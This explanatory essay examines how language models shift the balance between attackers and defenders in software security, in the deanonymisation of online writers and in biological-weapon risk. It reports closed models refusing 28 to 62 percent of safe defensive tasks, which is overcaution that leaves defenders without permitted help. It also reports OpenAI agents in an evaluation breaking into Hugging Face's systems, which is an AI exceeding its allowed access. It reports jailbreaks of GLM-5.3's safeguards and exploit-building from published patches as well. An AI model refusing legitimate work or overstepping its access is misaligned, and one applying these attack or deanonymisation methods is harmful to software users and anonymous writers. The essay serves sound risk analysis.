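Software flaws are easier to check than a paper's data, which helps attackers as much as defenders. Both search for flaws in the same way, so a model that gets better at searching helps both. The work that follows is different, because a defender reports the flaw to the program's maker, while an attacker builds an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw.

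### From discovery to installation

A defender has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, repair it, release the repair and get users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit before users install the repair.

Language models help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. A company that looks for flaws in its own program has a modest advantage, because it can search before releasing the program and has the source code (the text that programmers write), which outsiders often lack.

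Confirming that flaws are real takes defenders more work than attackers, because defenders have to deal with every plausible report, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works. In early 2026, Anthropic had one of its Claude models search nearly 6,000 files of code from the web browser Firefox. By the time the researchers had validated and submitted the first flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the researchers to send all their findings without checking each one, and they submitted 112 reports. Newer models can build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, which saves defenders time but also gives an attacker most of what they need.

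Language models help defenders most in repairing flaws, since attackers have no equivalent task. But a repair must remove the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, so it usually needs human review.

Once a repair is released, models help attackers more than defenders. A published repair reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still vulnerable. Few people used to have the expertise to work out an attack from a repair. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs and 8 of 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours to build, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

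Attackers can now turn a published security repair into a working attack with a model that anyone can download. Firefox is open source, so its developers often publish a repair before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out in September and October 2026. For all six versions, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours.

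Some details make this less alarming. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after the team had spent about another $100,000. But an attacker who has paid the set-up costs once can reuse the work, and none of the companies that ran the model for the researchers blocked them.

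Installation depends least on language models. Axios notes that companies often test updates before installing them, in case they crash their systems, and that many updates require downtime. A model could help with the testing, but a hospital still has to decide when it can switch off a scanner. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier.

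### Attack and defence on the same software

A 2025 competition suggested that language models can repair many of the software flaws they find. In August, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and tried to repair them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The competition didn't measure how well the same systems could attack, and planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of testing.

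BountyBench, a 2025 paper from a Stanford-led team, compared attack and defense directly. It used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. AI agents had to find a flaw without a description, exploit a flaw they had been told about, or repair one. The highest success rates were 12.5 percent for finding, 67.5 percent for exploiting and 90 percent for repairing. The coding assistants sold by OpenAI and Anthropic repaired 87.5 to 90 percent of the flaws but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 percent, while agents the researchers built had closer success rates on the two tasks.

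These results favour defenders only after someone has found the flaw and told them about it. At the time, finding flaws was hard for both sides. The test also ended when the repaired program worked, before anyone had to install it.

The newest of these tests asks whether models help defenders while refusing to help attackers. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, took 430 programs with known flaws and gave ten models three separate tasks for each:

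1. Find and explain the flaw.
2. Demonstrate it, for instance by making the program crash.
3. Build an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as reading private data.

The researchers counted explaining a flaw as safe and exploiting it as risky. Demonstrations are harder to classify. One that only causes a crash may leave an attacker with months of work, but for some flaws the demonstration is already a usable attack. Three security experts therefore scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning less work remained, and the researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as safe. To check the scale, they gave two models a finished demonstration and asked for an exploit. With demonstrations that scored 4, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. Neither model succeeded with demonstrations that scored 1.

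Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning that their developers run them and can block requests. Five of these refused every risky request, but they did so by refusing all demonstrations and exploits, including the 157 demonstrations that the experts considered safe. Some also refused to explain flaws. Overall, the five refused between 28 and 62 percent of safe requests. The three open-weight models almost never refused. They completed 62 to 68 percent of the safe tasks that the researchers could check automatically, and 59 to 64 percent of the risky ones.

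An attacker with a downloaded model may therefore get more help than a defender with a stronger closed one. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 78 percent of the safe tasks it accepted, compared with 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but it accepted fewer than four in ten safe tasks. It accepted even fewer when the researchers added a sentence or two saying that the request was for work on a security team, a test of a client's system or coursework. Almost all the refusals by closed models came from the companies' separate filters, which a company could adjust for customers whose identity it has checked.

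Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already run into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into its systems. Leading American models declined to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

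CyberDualEval is a limited comparison of attack and defence. It doesn't test repair, where the earlier results were best for defenders. Each model attempted each task once, with a limit of five million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and CyberDualEval reports no costs in dollars. The flaws were already known, so models may have read about some of them in training. The experts gave the same score in only about half of their paired ratings, though they agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a demonstration was safe or risky.

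### Why attackers might gain first

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders in the short term. They reviewed each stage of attack and defence and found that defenders used AI to detect threats but had not widely adopted it to sort reports of flaws or repair the flaws. Finding more flaws doesn't make anyone safer if repairs don't keep up. They also found that most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations, while AI attacks on people, such as phishing, were already common.

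They think a coordinated effort could eventually shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. AI developers would test new models for dangerous abilities and give defenders access first. Defenders would use AI at every stage, including repair, and combine it with older tools that analyse code systematically. Programmers would design software to be secure from the start, where possible with mathematical proofs that certain kinds of attack can't succeed. Secure design would help defenders most because it removes whole groups of flaws at once, but it doesn't protect the enormous amount of software already in use.

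Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, instead expect AI to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because the side that is ahead has less left to gain. For example, attackers are ahead when one careless employee can let them into the whole company, so AI helps the defender more. A company that checks every request for access is ahead of its attackers, who have to succeed several times in a row, so AI helps the attackers more.

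Garg and Dev present this idea as a hypothesis and offer no measurements. The weaker side doesn't always gain more from a new tool. A company that can't install the repairs it already has will gain little from a model that writes more of them. Even if the gap narrows, total harm can rise if AI draws more people into cybercrime, as Garg and Dev also expect.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

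The clearest attempt to give defenders access first began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in usage credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access.

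*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, September 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That total counts flaws found, whether or not they were repaired.

Firefox is the best-documented success. Its developers repaired 22 security flaws in one version of the browser with an earlier Claude model, then 271 in the next major round with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly serious, and that monthly security repairs rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. So a well-staffed project can speed up its repairs more than tenfold, but most open-source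 projects could not match Mozilla's paid engineers, who worked on this around the clock.

It is less clear how much of this progress came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated exploiting flaws and finding them separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

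The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws added to public records was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. One security company claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

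curl, the project that had struggled with false reports, was a demanding test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could. This doesn't mean that curl had run out of flaws. By Stenberg's figures, other people were helping the project confirm around five a month.

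Epoch AI concludes that the model probably helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This matters because people have limited time to check reports. But the model's clearest advance was in building exploits, which suggests that keeping it from attackers for a while mattered at least as much as giving it to defenders.

### How long the head start lasts

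A restricted release protects people only until attackers can get a similar model. Estimates of that delay are fairly consistent. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found later that year that the delay had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

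For Mythos Preview, the head start was between four and seven months, depending on which model counts as its equal. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, describe GLM-5.3 as similarly strong to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Counting Barry's delay back from GLM-5.3's release would put it at the level of models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer published its parameters in November, is a safer comparison. AISI found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview.

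Once developers release a comparable open-weight model, they can't take it back. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models that had their safeguards on. Price is unlikely to stop attackers either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of their chances against a well-protected company.

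The head start can also end early for some attacks. In CyberDualEval, GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, completed 41 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. An attacker with an account might not need to wait for an open-weight model.

Open-weight models also help defenders, particularly those who were not invited into Glasswing. Z.ai launched a programme to scan open-source projects with one of its models. A volunteer can accept such an offer on the same day that an attacker downloads the model, but has no head start over the attacker.

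Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how long repair and installation take:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| A maker repairs a reported flaw before the finder publishes it | Up to 90 days, by custom |
| Firefox or Chrome sends out its next regular update | Up to 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 builds an exploit from a published Firefox repair | 12 to 48 hours |
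| An organisation fixes an exploited flaw in a firewall or similar device | 32 days (median) |
| A maker repairs a device it no longer supports | Usually never |

The 32-day figure comes from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which also found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of such flaws during the year.

The same restricted release can be long enough to protect Firefox users but far too short to protect a factory. Suppose the release gives defenders a head start of 180 days. If a maker takes 90 days to repair a flaw and release the fix, and the factory takes 32 days to install it, the process takes 122 days, so the factory is protected in time only from flaws found in the first 58 days. If a browser's developers need two weeks for a repair and users receive it within another week, the process takes 21 days, so flaws found in the first 159 days are fixed for users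 before the head start ends.

Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, which may be too long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that this custom depends on outdated assumptions, including that whoever found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. If many people search the same program with similar models, several will find the same flaw, which makes every week of waiting more dangerous.

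### What is temporary and what persists

The backlog of old flaws in well-maintained software looks temporary. As in the example of the 100 flaws, searching can favour attackers at first and defenders later, when both sides find nearly everything. Reaching that later stage requires progress like Firefox's 271 repairs in one version. The transition may still be rough. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that so many critical flaws became public at once in October 2026 that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert thinks the strain on the people who respond to such flaws may be a sign that the system is working. A successful search would produce a wave of disclosures, but such a wave is also dangerous for anyone who is slow to install repairs.

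"Temporary" could still mean several years, because programmers keep adding code and each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. The best remedy for new code is to search it for flaws with the strongest available model before release, when no attacker has a copy.

Defenders can shorten the delay between publishing a repair and installing it, but they probably can't eliminate it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready for users and testing them faster. Even weekly updates leave time for an attack. If developers published repairs evenly through the week and sent them all to users at the end, about 70 percent would be public for more than two days before users got them, and GLM-5.3 never needed more than two days to develop an attack. Companies that test every update before installing it are exposed for longer. Digital Today, a Korean technology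 news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure.

Keeping repairs private also hurts open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review their code. And it offers less protection than it used to, because models can increasingly examine the finished program and work out what changed, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

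Organisations could instead repair software themselves, without waiting for its maker. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which companies use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products. A bank with a strong security team would get repairs sooner this way. But a repair that the maker hasn't tested might break the product, and the next official update might undo the repair.

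Defenders are at the most lasting disadvantage with devices that nobody updates, such as an old home router or a hospital machine whose maker has gone out of business. Better models help attackers find flaws in these devices, while the defender's repairs are useless unless somebody can install them. Every flaw found stays open until the owner gets rid of the device, so a head start of seven months, or even seven years, makes no difference unless the owner uses it to act.

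A model can still help by identifying which equipment on a hospital's list no longer receives updates and suggesting which connections to block. The hospital can then separate those machines from the internet, which protects them even if nobody repairs the flaws. But it has to know that the machines exist and eventually pay to replace them. The owner of a cheap home router has less reason to keep track of it or replace it, since criminals often use such devices to attack somebody else.

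## Identifying anonymous writers and monitoring dissent

Language models increase the risk that people who post under false names will be identified. A model can work out personal facts from ordinary remarks and use them to find the writer's name, which researchers call deanonymisation. Someone who posted under a false name in 2015 can't remove those remarks from copies that other people have made.

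### What gives a writer away

Few people who post anonymously say where they live, but many mention things that only a local would. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

To measure this ability, the researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and noted facts such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess agreed with them on 85.5 percent of the facts, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time. This is good evidence that a model can replace a careful reader, but it doesn't show that most posts reveal their writer's income, because the test covered only facts that the researchers could infer themselves with reasonable confidence. When a commercial tool masked the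 place names it found, GPT-4 still got 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

A few common facts can together identify someone. Suppose a writer is a woman living in a city of a million adults. If half of the adults are women, one in 50 is her age and one in 500 shares her job as a dental hygienist, about 20 people fit all three, assuming the facts are independent. One more detail that a twentieth of people share, such as having grown up abroad, narrows this to about one person.

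### From facts to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could identify writers by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and usernames from what these users had written. An AI agent with web search then identified 67 percent of them. When it named someone, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

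They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists and built a system that compares large numbers of profiles:

| Task | People or profiles | Share identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 people | 67% | 90% |
| Name scientists from partly redacted interviews | 33 people | 27% | 82% |
| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | 987 people, about 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
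| Match a Reddit user's film comments in different communities | 9,781 people | 3% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments, a year apart | 5,000 people, 10,000 profiles | about 33% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn task, an older matching method without a language model identified 0.1 percent of people at the same precision. The film comments were hard to match because about half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Among those who had mentioned ten or more in both, the system identified 48 percent at 90 percent precision. The result for the scientists is the least certain because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the agent was right.

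The shares in the table probably overstate how often people who try to stay hidden would be identified. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, someone who links a forum account to a professional profile may never have cared about anonymity. In every test in the table, the person's other profile or real identity was also available to be found. An attacker trying to identify an anonymous blogger usually doesn't know whether the blogger has any other account.

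The researchers calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9 percent of matches, with 90 percent of its answers correct. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than for the others. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million targets without a match, and the test included just 5,000 such targets. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of its answers would be correct.

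### Recognising a writer from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching for anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. One collection they used contained 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had published a list of its reviewers, but never the reviews or who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, its accuracy rose to 76 percent when it could choose from the list of reviewers.

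Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69 percent of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. Someone who has published little is therefore fairly safe from this method, though not from an agent that can search the web.

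The models' explanations mention both style and content. In one correct answer about a signed review, Fable 5.2 relied on the reviewer's British spelling, position in a specialist debate and description of their own field. Disguising the style would have hidden only the spelling.

### Rewriting before publication

A model that can find these clues can also help remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess personal facts from a text and explain its reasoning, while another rewrote the passages that had given the facts away. They repeated this on each new version. On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 could infer 87 percent of the facts from the original text, 66 percent after a commercial tool masked it, and 42 percent after five rounds of rewriting. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still identify 46 percent of countries but only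 1.3 percent of cities.

Each round cost less than four cents per comment but also changed what the writer had said. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters scored how well the text kept its meaning at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The masking tool scored lower, at 0.47, because it left gaps that made short comments hard to follow.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested rewriting against agents that could search the web. They used 53 real interviews whose speakers an earlier agent had apparently identified. Their own method, AURA, first looks for facts that make this particular speaker easy to find and then rewrites only the risky passages. To measure the loss, they counted how many combinations of a fact about the speaker and a point the speaker made could still be recovered from the new text:

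| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| Ask a model once, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting by Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, adapted to each speaker | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Replace words at random, with a strict mathematical privacy guarantee | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover three attacking models. AURA is clearly the best compromise in the table, but it still loses about a quarter of the information and leaves some speakers identifiable. Li and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may find clues that these three missed.

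Style is easier to hide. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a rewriting method that uses an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop. The method lowered a standard score for recognising the author from 66 to 26 out of 100, and the text stayed readable. But paraphrasing protects well-known writers much less. Desai and colleagues had a model disguise 34 stories by writers whom Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. Opus named 32 of the writers from the original stories and, on average, 27.5 from the disguised versions.

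Sometimes the information a writer wants to disclose also helps identify them. If five people attended a meeting at which a minister ordered a massacre, an accurate account of the meeting narrows the source to those five, whatever its style. The source can leave out details that only a participant would know, but without them a journalist may not believe the account.

### Text that is already public

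Better models improve both at identifying anonymous writers and at disguising their writing, so a person who writes something today can use a current model to hide from current attackers. The same person can't rewrite ten years of posts that other people have copied, and attackers can analyze those posts again with each new model. This is a structural gap, meaning a disadvantage that remains when both sides get better models.

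The experiments above contain examples. The Reddit comments that GPT-4 analysed in 2023 came from a public archive and dated from 2012 to early 2016. The conference reviews were six years old when Fable 5.2 identified their authors. Nobody in 2020 could have disguised a review with a model as capable as the ones that can now identify who wrote it.

Small improvements in models can expose many writers over time. If each year's models identified 5 percent of the writers who were still anonymous, about 40 percent of the original group would be identified after ten years. New information about a writer also helps the attacker. A post about an unusual job might not reveal who wrote it until the writer's employer puts a staff list online.

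People are somewhat protected by the age of their old posts. They move, change jobs and lose interest in old subjects, which makes their accounts harder to match, and many old secrets stop mattering. But Lermen and colleagues matched about a third of Reddit users across a one-year gap. Being identified can also become more dangerous with time, since a joke about a politician that was harmless in 2015 may be a crime after a change of government.

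### Deletion, limits on collection and false trails

Deleting old posts is worthwhile because it keeps them from anyone who hasn't copied them yet. But it doesn't remove archived copies or, as Desai and colleagues point out, what existing models have learned about the writer.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can collect posts and restrict bulk downloads. These limits would hinder someone who wants to compare a million accounts, but they would hardly affect a stalker who reads one person's page, and they wouldn't stop the platform itself or a government that can demand its records. Such limits also hinder outside researchers who look for networks of fake accounts.

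Developers can train models to refuse requests to identify someone, but these requests are hard to recognise. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals because their system splits the work into summarising, searching and ranking, which are ordinary tasks. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's coding tool, it declined to answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, but it declined for only 14 when they connected to it directly. So a developer could probably make refusals more common, at least for explicit requests.

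Refusals matter less if open-weight models can identify people just as well. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and asked agents to name them. The five best set-ups correctly named 47 to 48 percent, and two of these used open-weight models. Closed models may still be better at recognising a writer from memory, since the one open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested named only 5 percent of the ICML reviewers.

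A writer can also plant false details. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones in 143 interviews where at least one agent had identified the interviewee. The agents' average success rate fell from 75 to 34 percent, compared with 62 percent when names were masked, and every agent failed on 44 of the interviews. But several agents noticed that the false facts contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. A writer with years of genuine posts would face the same problem, because new false details have to fit everything already online. False details also mislead honest readers and can lead an attacker to an innocent person who matches them.

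### When a government does the searching

The best public evidence of how governments use language models against their critics comes from developers that have caught them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, possibly in China, who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, the tool was meant to search X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for extremist, political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably from China, that asked for help designing such systems.

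These users asked for help with designing or selling the tools, and OpenAI didn't see the tools in use. A case involving a person linked to Chinese law enforcement is more revealing. ChatGPT refused to help this person discredit Japan's prime minister, but status reports that the person later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the wider effort against critics in China and abroad involved at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, along with AI models that the operators ran themselves.

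The reports described forged documents, mass complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, and messages from people who posed as American officials to frighten critics. The reports are one person's account of the work, and officials may exaggerate their successes to superiors. But OpenAI also found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. It has little evidence about the models that the operators ran locally.

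Language models help censors mainly by making messages cheaper to read. Suppose a government collects ten million messages a day. If each official can read 2,000 a day, it needs 5,000 officials to read them all. If a model reads each message for a hundredth of a cent and flags 1 percent, the model costs $1,000 a day and 50 officials can read the flagged messages.

Accuracy also matters less to a censor than to most defenders. If 1,000 of the ten million messages come from people organising a protest, about 99 percent of the flags are wrong. A company couldn't use an email filter that deleted 100,000 harmless messages a day, but a censor can use one because the people whose messages disappear have nowhere to complain, and some of them will write more cautiously afterwards. For the same reason, the police can use a deanonymisation system that is often wrong, questioning all ten people on a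 list to find the one who wrote the pamphlet.

A government has powers that a dissident with the same model lacks. It can order a phone company to reveal who used a connection at a certain time, which may identify a writer even if the text contains no clues. If the law requires people to show identity documents before they open an account, the platform already has the name. The government can also combine posts with travel, tax and payment records that the dissident can't see, and it can block access to foreign models. A dissident who uses a model to identify an anonymous censor can publish the censor's name, but the government can put the dissident in prison.

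### What models offer the people watched

People under surveillance can still use models to rewrite what they publish, translate reports for readers abroad, and recognise phishing emails aimed at their accounts. A model can also help a human rights group sort thousands of testimonies or compare official statements with leaked documents. When officials use a foreign company's model, the company may expose their methods, as OpenAI did. This exposure helps critics recognise a forged letter or someone posing as an American official.

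Where the model runs matters, because a person who sends a draft to a company's model shows the company the original, with all its clues. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined services that hide the sender's account but let the model's provider see the text. It found that rewriting the text had a negligible effect on whether the provider could identify the writer. A company under the government's control could also have its chatbot ask users for information. In simulated conversations by Staab and colleagues in 2023, a chatbot secretly instructed to learn the user's location, age and sex got 59 percent of these facts right, even though the simulated users were told not to reveal them.

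Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids this, and AURA worked about as well with open-weight models as with a closed one. But the models in that test need a powerful computer, and smaller ones may miss more clues. The writer still has to send the rewritten post over a network the government may control. The original draft may also remain on the computer, where the police can find it if they search the writer's home.

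## Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the most cited example of a malicious use that language models can't defend against. An attack may depend on knowledge, which a model can supply, while defence requires vaccines, masks, ventilation and hospitals.

### The argument

AI developers themselves are among the people who make the argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls biological misuse "one of the most serious risks of frontier AI models". The argument usually runs as follows:

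1. Making a biological weapon takes expertise that few people have, and language models reduce how much of it an attacker needs.
2. A single success could harm a very large number of people, because some diseases spread.
3. Nobody can undo the deaths.
4. Physical countermeasures take months or longer to make and distribute.
5. Attacks are so rare that defenders have little to learn from.

An email provider sees thousands of phishing attempts a day and can measure how many its filter misses. Biological attacks are too rare for defenders to measure their failures this way. If the chance of an attack were 5 percent a year, there would be a 36 percent chance of no attack in 20 years. If it were 1 percent, the chance would be 82 percent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is right, or whether the defences work.

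Everything in the list except the first step was already true before language models existed. The case against the models depends on how much expertise they supply, which is disputed. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the heads of AI companies warn of weapons designed with AI, but quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough.

### What the trials found

The first careful studies found little benefit from using language models. In 2024, the research institute RAND asked 36 people to plan a hypothetical attack, some with a language model and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students that year. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.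 Both studies evaluated written answers, and the models they used are now long out of date.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such knowledge can also help novices, at least with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that experts had tried. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

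Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher. Their tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from three companies, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

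Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference would have been statistically significant only if the model group had succeeded more than twice as often. The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out that they doubled the chance of success.

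If participants failed because they lacked manual skill, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, 56 people in the model group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models.

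Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it with people in a laboratory. The 29 participants may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case correct advice would have helped the others less than the 41 percent suggests.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This is a judgement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

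Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices because they need less help and can spot bad advice. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The reviewers considered none of the plans fully viable. The published laboratory trials have tested only novices, so there is no comparable evidence on how much models help experts with practical work.

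### What developers concluded about their newest models

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

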